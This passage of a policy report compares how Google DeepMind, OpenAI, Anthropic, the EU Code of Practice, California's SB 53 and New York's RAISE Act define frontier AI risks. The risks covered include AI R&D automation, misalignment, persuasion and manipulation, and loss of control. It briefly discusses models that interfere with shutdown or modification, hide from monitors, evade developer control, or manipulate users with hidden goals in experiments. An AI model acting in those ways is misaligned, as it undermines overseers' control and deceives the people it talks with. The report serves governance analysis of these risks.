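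That version still listed AI research as a form of misuse. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published in September, gave it its own section. DeepMind reasoned that a model that could do AI research might be better at undermining human control, might tempt companies to use AI more widely and riskily, and could help outsiders build other powerful models. Only the last of these is misuse. DeepMind also began requiring a safety review before it used such a model internally on a large scale.

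In the same version, Google DeepMind (2025) renamed deceptive alignment "misalignment" and described the concern as models that interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. But the section was "illustrative only", and DeepMind set no rules for how much of this risk it would accept.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on April 17, 2026, merged the two into one domain, "ML R&D and misalignment". DeepMind lists the merger among its changes but doesn't explain it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, presumes that the two risks have similar threat models and need similar safeguards.

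Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical capability levels and mark abilities that could cause "significant" but not "severe" harm. One covers CBRN weapons. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, and repeats the first level of 2025 almost word for word. Once a model reaches this second level, Google DeepMind now periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company such as automating AI research, and adds safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous.

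Misalignment therefore gained a procedure but ended up in the lower tier, even though that tier includes models that might significantly undermine human control. Only the merged domain's two critical levels require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and both concern AI research. DeepMind in effect treats skill at AI research as the sign that misalignment could become severe. A model that was very good at hiding from its monitors but mediocre at research would stay in the lower tier, and DeepMind has removed the 2025 level for models that a monitor cannot catch. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the stealth threshold "notably vague" because it doesn't specify which tests would show that a model had reached it.

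DeepMind's threshold for faster research has also become vaguer. In 2024, its example was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025, it was a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The two are equivalent if hardware and algorithms contribute equally, as they do in Anthropic's example. Since September 2025, the threshold has had no number and has applied only once a model "has been used" to accelerate progress. The previous wording also covered models that could be used that way. DeepMind may therefore not recognise the acceleration until it is under way.

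### Three definitions side by side

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Automated R&D in key domains | AI self-improvement | ML R&D and misalignment |
| Lower threshold for AI research | None | Equivalent to a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | None |
| Replacing researchers | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of the cost | A superhuman research scientist | Any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |
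| Speeding up progress | Double the pace, plausibly because of automation | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
| Threshold for misaligned AI | Yes, as a separate category | No | Yes, in the same domain but at the lower tier |

The companies' reasons have converged more than their thresholds have. In 2023, OpenAI mainly feared a runaway process and Anthropic mainly feared theft. All three companies now worry that AI will improve faster than people can assess and control it.

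The three companies would often rate the same model differently. A model that could replace a company's whole research staff at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's test but not DeepMind's threshold for automation. OpenAI would rate it Critical only if it was also superhuman or made progress five times faster. If a model gave every researcher an excellent assistant but left the overall pace unchanged, OpenAI would rate it High, but it would fall below the other two companies' thresholds for AI research.

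The consequences differ as well. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model applies here too. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model at a critical level or puts it to high-risk use internally, but not before it develops the model further. Anthropic plans ambitious security research and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development. It commits to delaying a model mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker.

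The order of events is consistent with the companies having copied one another, but if they did, they copied the category much more closely than its definition. DeepMind gave AI research its own domain in May 2024, Anthropic added a threshold five months later, and OpenAI followed in April 2025, acknowledging that it had drawn on its peers' updated frameworks. DeepMind's February 2025 version also closely resembles Anthropic's current test, since it combined a doubled pace of progress with full automation at a competitive cost. But DeepMind has since moved away from that wording, and OpenAI never adopted it.

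All three also measure a model against their own researchers or their own progress. Google DeepMind argues that this is good evidence because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. That is sensible, but the same model could cross the threshold at one company and not at another because their staff or working methods differ. Outsiders also can't check the best evidence, because it is inside the companies.

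## Persuasion, dropped by OpenAI and adopted by Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2026

Of the three early developers, only OpenAI initially had a threshold for persuasion. It dropped the category in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation five months later, and by the end of the year it was the only one of the three with such a threshold.

### How OpenAI scored GPT-4o

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a persuasion score above medium would have delayed a model's release. The upper levels described effects on whole countries, which no experiment can reproduce, so OpenAI's tests compared the model with human writers and speakers instead.

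OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated August 8, covers a model that works with text, images and sound. OpenAI set its risk thresholds before testing. For text, it measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on selected political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. DT Next, an Indian news outlet, reported that the AI was no more persuasive overall but did better than the human writing in three of twelve comparisons. For voice, GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk low for voice and just inside medium for text.

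GPT-4o scored low in the other three categories, and OpenAI described its overall persuasion score as "borderline medium". Persuasion was therefore the model's highest-rated risk, though not high enough to hold up its release. Matching a professional writer on a few political topics is far short of OpenAI's standard for High, a "country-wide change agent", and the experiment could not show how a model would get from one to the other.

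### Why OpenAI removed the category

In the framework of April 15, 2025, OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion. It said the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It also thought many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It would now rely on other measures:

- The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views.
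- Its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying with its tools.
- Its staff investigate misuse, including covert influence operations.
- It supports an industry standard and state bills in Florida and California on content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of media came from.

OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. But persuasion, unlike autonomous replication, is not one of the framework's research categories, so the framework does not commit OpenAI to developing better tests for it.

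The definition doesn't fully explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, because the 2023 framework had already set the bar at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and still included persuasion. Either OpenAI had changed its mind about how much damage persuasion could do, or it had never worked out how a swayed election would cause losses on that scale. It published no analysis showing which was the case.

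Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader question for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the original framework, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He also thought a company was bound to fail if it defended only against dangers it could describe in detail. That objection is fair because AI keeps surprising its developers, but a company that accepted it without limit could never exclude any risk from its framework.

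OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal compliance, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. This is the only sign since OpenAI dropped persuasion that it may be tracking persuasion again.

### Why Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind announced its new threshold for harmful manipulation on September 22, 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that the threshold put into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. That research included a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, among them Toby Shevlane, who had also co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. A DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for manipulation, including studies with human participants. The European Union's code of practice, published that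 summer, also named harmful manipulation.

A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and must reasonably be expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind treats this as a misuse risk, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. It calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

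DeepMind's term "manipulation" is narrower than OpenAI's "persuasion". *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives the example of two models advising someone about their health. One supplies facts that help the person choose well, and the other uses fear to push them into a harmful choice. Only the second manipulates the person, because it bypasses their reasoning.

The framework's threshold, however, counts only "outcome harms", such as financial loss, physical injury or the erosion of democracy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates these from "process harms", which are damage to a person's ability to decide freely. DeepMind concentrated its search for severe outcome harms on the areas where its experts judged them "least remote", a relative judgment that does not imply that they are close.

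The November 2025 report also contains the first published test against the threshold. DeepMind recruited 610 people in Britain. It had 421 of them talk with a model that was instructed to change their minds and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. DeepMind concluded that the model was not near its alert threshold, the warning level below the main one. It gave no figure for that threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the model was.

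In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for models at its manipulation threshold, but it did the same for weapons and cyberattacks. It did not add one of its new tracked capability levels for manipulation, although a lower tier would seem to suit harm that builds up from many small effects.

### What DeepMind's larger study found

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) extended this work to nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated an opinion or preference from 0 to 100, then either had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they rated the opinion or preference again and decided whether to act on it, sometimes with money from their bonus payment.

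Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. Others talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive them or make things up.

| Subject | Decision | Actions offered | Gemini 3 Pro compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Sign a petition; donate part of a bonus | Better at strengthening and reversing opinions and at getting signatures; no clear difference in donations |
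| Finance | How to divide a sum between a safe fund and a risky one | See an adviser; invest a bonus | Better at strengthening and reversing preferences and at getting people to invest; no clear difference in requests for advice |
| Health | Which of two food supplements to prefer | See an adviser; give up part of a bonus for a trial | Better at reversing preferences, but only with instructions to manipulate; worse at strengthening them without such instructions |

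The instructions to manipulate affected the model's writing more than people's behavior. In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its responses when it had those instructions and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. But on most measures it was no more effective with the instructions than without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple comparisons.

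It is therefore hard to say how much manipulation, as opposed to ordinary argument, the study detected. In finance, where the effects were largest, conversation may have helped people understand the funds better than the cards did. In health, the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, so the model looked weaker by comparison. Results from India also differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every comparison, so a company that tests only British volunteers could miss a lot.

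The funds, supplements and charities were all fictional, because researchers can't ethically trick people into real losses. The study can show that a model changes small decisions in an experiment, but not that the same model would cause harm at the severe scale the threshold requires.

### How persuasive models are in politics

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with people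 who had no persuasive conversation.

A conversation lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model as released, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversations with OpenAI's models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

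They also measured what made a model more persuasive:

- **Size:** ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Later training:** two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Instructions:** telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.
- **Personal information:** tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

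The weak effect of tailoring is surprising because many warnings about AI propaganda assume that a model will exploit what it knows about each person. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but those claims also tended to become less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, though, since a model instructed to fabricate information made more of them but was no more persuasive.

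Akbulut and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI could sway voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with relevant facts and evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) found that models can be more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to succeed.

These findings make OpenAI's GPT-4o result look dated, but they still don't measure severe harm. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot. A shift on an opinion scale also doesn't mean that someone will vote differently.

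### The case for usage rules

Persuasion causes harm through the decisions of many people, usually over weeks or months. During that time, opponents can reply, journalists can investigate, and people who were persuaded can change their minds. Such responses don't help someone already infected with an engineered virus. Google DeepMind accepts part of this argument, citing the slower pace of harm and the possibility of "social defenses" as reasons not to require more expensive security for manipulative models.

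The ability to persuade is also hard to separate from a model's usefulness. If models persuade mainly by giving people relevant information, a threshold for persuasion could penalise a model for explaining things well. Rules about use can distinguish a doctor's chatbot from a covert political campaign even when both rely on the same skill.

Holding back a frontier model might not achieve much either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies, and applied it to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who can do this doesn't need OpenAI's best model, so a society-wide response may protect people better than one company's release policy.

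### The case for a threshold

Akbulut and colleagues argue that low-level harm to many individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. A popular chatbot has far more conversations than any human campaign. Manipulation may be most dangerous when a single decision has lasting consequences, such as how someone invests their savings or whether they accept medical treatment. DeepMind's threshold covers such "high stakes contexts", while OpenAI's published alternatives are mostly about politics.

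Usage rules also work only if the company notices the misuse, and provenance records do little when people already know they are talking to a chatbot. A threshold makes the company measure a model's persuasive ability before release. The March 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why that could matter. It made the model considerably more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell by about 12.5 percentage points. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework less than three weeks after that version's date.

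Nobody has demonstrated a path from these experiments to a catastrophe, which weakens this case. But that is a better argument against halting a release than against testing. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a research category, with no threshold, while it studied whether such a path exists.

Tracking a category of risk doesn't guarantee that a developer's models will be more careful either. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and plainly harmful ideas. In a retest, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved and Google's Gemini had become worse, although Google was the only one of the three with a threshold for manipulation. The test measured whether the models would try, not whether they would succeed, so it doesn't show that Gemini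 had come closer to DeepMind's threshold.

### Why the same evidence led to different decisions

Hackenburg and colleagues published their larger experiments in July 2025, after OpenAI's announcement and before DeepMind's, so the two companies did not have exactly the same evidence when they decided. This explains little of the difference between their decisions, because DeepMind credited its own research for the new category, and OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework more than a year after the experiments came out.

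The companies' definitions of harm explain more of the disagreement. OpenAI measures harm in casualties and dollars. DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "expected harm at severe scale", gives no number for it, and includes damage to democracy among the possible outcomes. An experiment that finds a 12-point shift in political opinion can matter a great deal under DeepMind's definition and hardly at all under OpenAI's, so better measurements of persuasion would not resolve the disagreement.

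The split also shows that companies do not choose their risk categories only by imitation. DeepMind adopted persuasion as a category five months after OpenAI, its closest rival, publicly dropped it. Careful analysis does not lead every company to the same categories either, because each must first decide which harms are severe enough to count. So far that choice has had little practical effect on either company. GPT-4o's medium score for persuasion did not block its release, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed below DeepMind's warning level.

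## The list enters law, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice that commits developers who sign it to assess four AI risks. California enacted a shorter list that September, and New York adopted California's version in March 2026. Before these measures, a developer could add or drop a tracked category whenever it liked. Both lists include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the European list includes manipulation, and neither has a separate category for AI R&D automation.

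### From six European risks to four

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risks, but it doesn't list the risks. The EU's AI Office chose independent experts to list them in a code of practice, and the experts consulted hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society groups.

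Signing the Code is voluntary. A company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for new general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

The first draft of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice named six risks, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on December 19, 2024, and the final list is in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

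| Danger | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed, as loss of human oversight | Listed |
| AI R&D automation | Listed | An example of loss of human oversight | Partly covered by loss of control |
| Discrimination | Listed | Listed, if illegal and on a large scale | Only an example of other risks to consider |

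The second draft stopped listing AI R&D automation separately, just as Anthropic and OpenAI were starting to do so. In the final Code, loss of control can arise from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The ability to automate AI research also appears in a list of 14 abilities that might be a source of risk. It is unclear whether loss of control under the Code would cover a model that made human researchers five times as productive but left them firmly in charge, although OpenAI would probably rate such a model at least High for self-improvement.

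The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the required list to the optional one, according to Tech Policy Press. The drafters thought other parts of the AI Act and other European laws dealt with it better. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many of the AI Act's protections apply to finished products and may not apply to the company that trained the underlying model.

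The disagreement is over the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the Act's definition. If the phrase excludes any harm that a weaker model could also cause, ordinary bias doesn't qualify. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the number of people a model reaches should matter too, since developers build many products on the same few models. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is the Center's best argument, because here it accepts the drafters' test and tries to show that bias meets it. But a single finding about one dialect is weak evidence that bias in general gets worse as models improve.

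The drafters' decision brought the European list closer to the companies' lists. Most of the companies had left discrimination out of their frameworks, though for different reasons.

Other critics thought the whole list was too speculative. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, raised concerns about the selected risks in response to the first draft and repeated them in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third. It wanted companies to be able to concentrate on more immediate dangers without having to predict what AI will be like in several years.

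### How the drafters chose

The second draft gives the drafters' criteria. Some concern the nature of the harm: whether it happens quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do great damage. These resemble OpenAI's requirement that a severe harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The drafters also used practical criteria. They considered whether major international reports recognised a risk, whether developers could assess it, and whether there was "established practice", meaning that AI companies, scientists or others had already shown how to assess some part of it. This favoured dangers that companies were already testing for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and Anthropic had also tended towards dangers that somebody knew how to measure, so dangers without an existing test were at a disadvantage at every stage.

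Two of the drafters, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, co-wrote that 2023 paper. The second draft's list of worrying abilities includes many of the same ones as the paper, such as cyber offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion, long-term planning and AI development. In the final Code, the drafters kept the same four risks and the criteria about the nature of the harm, but left out the criteria about established practice and ease of assessment.

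### What the European list requires

The final Code defines the four risks broadly:

- **CBRN** covers accidents as well as attacks. A model can contribute by making weapons easier to obtain or by making them more destructive.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include self-replication, deception and misalignment.
- **Cyber offence** covers large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
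- **Harmful manipulation** means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

Autonomous replication had almost disappeared from companies' lists by the end of 2025, but the Code keeps it as one way people could lose control. The Code's definition of manipulation emphasises long conversations and personalised targeting. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the concern about conversations much better than the concern about personalised targeting.

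According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that follows the Code must always assess these four risks and also look for others. It must analyse each risk, compare it with limits set in advance, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. Because each company chooses its own limits, a developer could satisfy the Code on cyber offence with a much higher threshold than its rival's, and both would appear to track the same danger.

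The drafters expected these rules to cover only about five to fifteen companies. They were already worried that the 10²⁵ threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier.

### California's definition, clause by clause

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets and tests thresholds for abilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", so that term's definition determines which dangers the company must address.

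A catastrophic risk has to meet several conditions:

- **It is foreseeable and material.** A remote or trivial possibility doesn't count.
- **It comes from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model.** A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk before its release, while only the developer's own staff are using it.
- **The developer's activity would materially contribute to the harm.** It need not be the only cause.
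- **The harm is large enough.** More than 50 people would have to die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property would have to exceed $1 billion. Property includes intangible assets.
- **The harm comes from a single incident.** A thousand small frauds that add up to $1 billion would not obviously qualify.

These thresholds are far lower than those in most company frameworks. An AI-run attack on a hospital network that killed 60 patients would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later committee analysis lists it as 50.

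The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct. One is "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. This describes the quality of the help, whereas most companies ask how much the help would enable a particular person to do. A model that taught a novice each missing step might provide a lot of uplift without ever saying anything that only an expert would know.

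California's law also covers a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, when a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. This clause would not seem to apply if a criminal gang closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid, however many people died. Company thresholds and the European Code generally do cover models that make human attackers more effective. But California's clause is broader in that it includes crimes unrelated to computers or weapons.

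The third kind is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which counts only if the incident also causes deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale.

SB 53 makes three exceptions. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful military use. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third and most important exception covers information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives the same one. Anthropic excluded other companies' models from its baseline in 2023 for the same reason.

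The exception is hard to apply to weapons, though. A model might do most of its damage by collecting scattered public facts and turning them into a plan. Whether the law treats this as a catastrophic risk could depend on whether the plan was already available "in a substantially similar form".

The law does not list persuasion or AI R&D automation. Its clause on theft might cover a model that ran an enormous scam on its own, but the law would not cover one that swung an election. It does apply indirectly to AI research, because large developers have to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and regularly send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

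The three kinds of conduct also match the three examples in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, in the same sequence. The order was no longer in force when SB 53 passed, but the bill made much the same list state law.

### New York adopts California's definition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that the December text defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage.

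Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

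The agreed amendments made the law weaker than the bill the legislature had passed in the summer of 2025. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which had clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Adopting California's definition was only partly a concession, however, because it replaced the threshold of 100 deaths with one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which brought smaller disasters within the law. Since New York took its definition from California, the match between the two laws is not evidence that their legislatures independently reached the same conclusion about the risks.

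### Influence in both directions

California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the bill as an attempt to turn an expert group's recommendations into law. The companies were therefore not the bill's only source, but it requires the kind of document they had been publishing since 2023.

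The European drafters held workshops with developers, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that industry best practice and developers' experience informed the drafting. The second draft would have had each company improve its framework by taking account of other companies' published ones, which would have made some imitation part of complying with the Code. The final version instead calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which a company can hardly write without knowing what its competitors do.

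There is also good evidence that the rules changed what companies wrote. xAI cited the Code when it added harmful manipulation as a risk category. OpenAI covers manipulation in its document on legal compliance but not in its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind adopted the category two months after the final Code was published, although it credited its own research.

DeepMind's September 2025 framework also describes misaligned models as interfering with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The Code uses the same three verbs, in the same order, to define loss of control. DeepMind probably took the phrase from the Code, but the Code's drafters could have taken it from DeepMind or a common source during the consultation.

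METR turned the Code's list into text that developers could copy. It first published a template based on the Code's third draft. By November 2025, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) drew mainly on the final Code, and also on SB 53 and METR's survey of company frameworks. It names the four European risks and says the developer will always assess them.

The template also supplies details that the Code leaves to companies. In one example for cyber offence, a model reaches a risk tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warned that the document did not represent what it would recommend if there were no legal requirements. Even so, a developer could fill in the blanks and publish a framework with the standard categories without thinking much about why those categories were included. SB 53 adds some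 pressure to do this because it requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices".

Outside ratings may have a similar effect. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute used the Code's four risks as a reference when it compared leading developers' frameworks. A company whose framework left out one of those risks risked comparing poorly with its competitors, whether or not it had signed the Code.

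### Anthropic's two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet that law and other regulatory requirements. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, with tiers for judging how capable a model is in each category. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary account of what Anthropic thinks best practice should be.

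The voluntary policy has a different list. In version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for:

- producing known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- producing new chemical or biological weapons
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings
- automated R&D in key domains

Cyberattacks are not on this list or anywhere else in the 21 pages of Anthropic's own policy. The company included cyber threats in its first policy in 2023 but still had no threshold for them in May 2025. It now assigns tiers to cyber offence only in the compliance framework it wrote for regulators. Nuclear and radiological weapons also appear only in that framework.

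A footnote in the policy partly explains this. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it handles statutory definitions like California's in separate documents. For new biological and chemical weapons, the policy covers events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a cyberattack could easily meet the state's definition and fall far short of Anthropic's.

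Anthropic may still track cyber offence, since its voluntary policy sets only a minimum list of threats for its regular Risk Reports. The company wrote that much of the compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, so SB 53 may have changed where Anthropic records its approach more than what it tests. But anyone who compared only the companies' compliance documents would overestimate how far they agree about which dangers matter most.

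Automated R&D, by contrast, has one of the most detailed thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy, but the company did not name it among the risks in its compliance framework, and SB 53 does not list it. The law therefore made Anthropic's public list longer in one place but did not require the category on which the company had spent much of its recent effort.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that once transparency practices are law, developers can't quietly abandon them as models become more capable or competition grows. A company that already does this work would naturally want its competitors to have to do it too.

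### What Anthropic wants governments to cover

In 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law that would make developers explain how they handle serious risks. Its examples of these risks were CBRN harms and "misaligned model autonomy", but not cyberattacks.

By June 2026 the company wanted considerably more. Its Advanced AI Framework, published by Anthropic (2026) mainly with the US federal government in mind, would require developers to test for four risks:

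- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control
- automated research and development

Anthropic chose these four risks because it considered the potential harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the proposal, gives a reason for each. AI could make it cheaper to develop dangerous viruses. The company's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. More capable systems could become much harder to contain if they acted outside their developers' control, and automated research could make the other three dangers worse.

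The table compares the four lists:

| Danger | Federal proposal, 2025 | Compliance framework | Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Voluntary policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cyber offence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
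| Automated R&D | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic added cyber offence to its requests to Congress after California had put it into state law and after Anthropic's own models had become much better at finding software flaws. It gives the models' improvement as one of its reasons, but not the California law. The improvement is a convincing reason, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's voluntary policy, updated a month later, still has no cyber threshold.

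In its June proposal, Anthropic also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with that of SB 53, a law its earlier practices had helped to shape. The definition fits automated R&D poorly because faster research does not directly cause 50 deaths in a single incident. The proposal therefore covers automated R&D where it could accelerate or amplify the other three risks. Amazon justifies its AI R&D category similarly.

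The choice of categories would matter more under this proposal than it does under SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. Anthropic wants independent experts to examine models for each of the four risks, and wants governments to have the power to block or deter unsafe releases. One proposed option would allow a government agency to act if a company's assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the listed categories. The agency would have no such grounds to act against a model that was dangerous mainly because it could manipulate voters.

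Anthropic accepts that the list may need to change. It is also more confident about how to address some risks than others. For biology, it recommends measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, and for cyberattacks, replacing outdated software in critical infrastructure. Anthropic says its ideas for making society more resilient to loss of control and automated R&D are much less developed.

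### Putting SB 53 into practice

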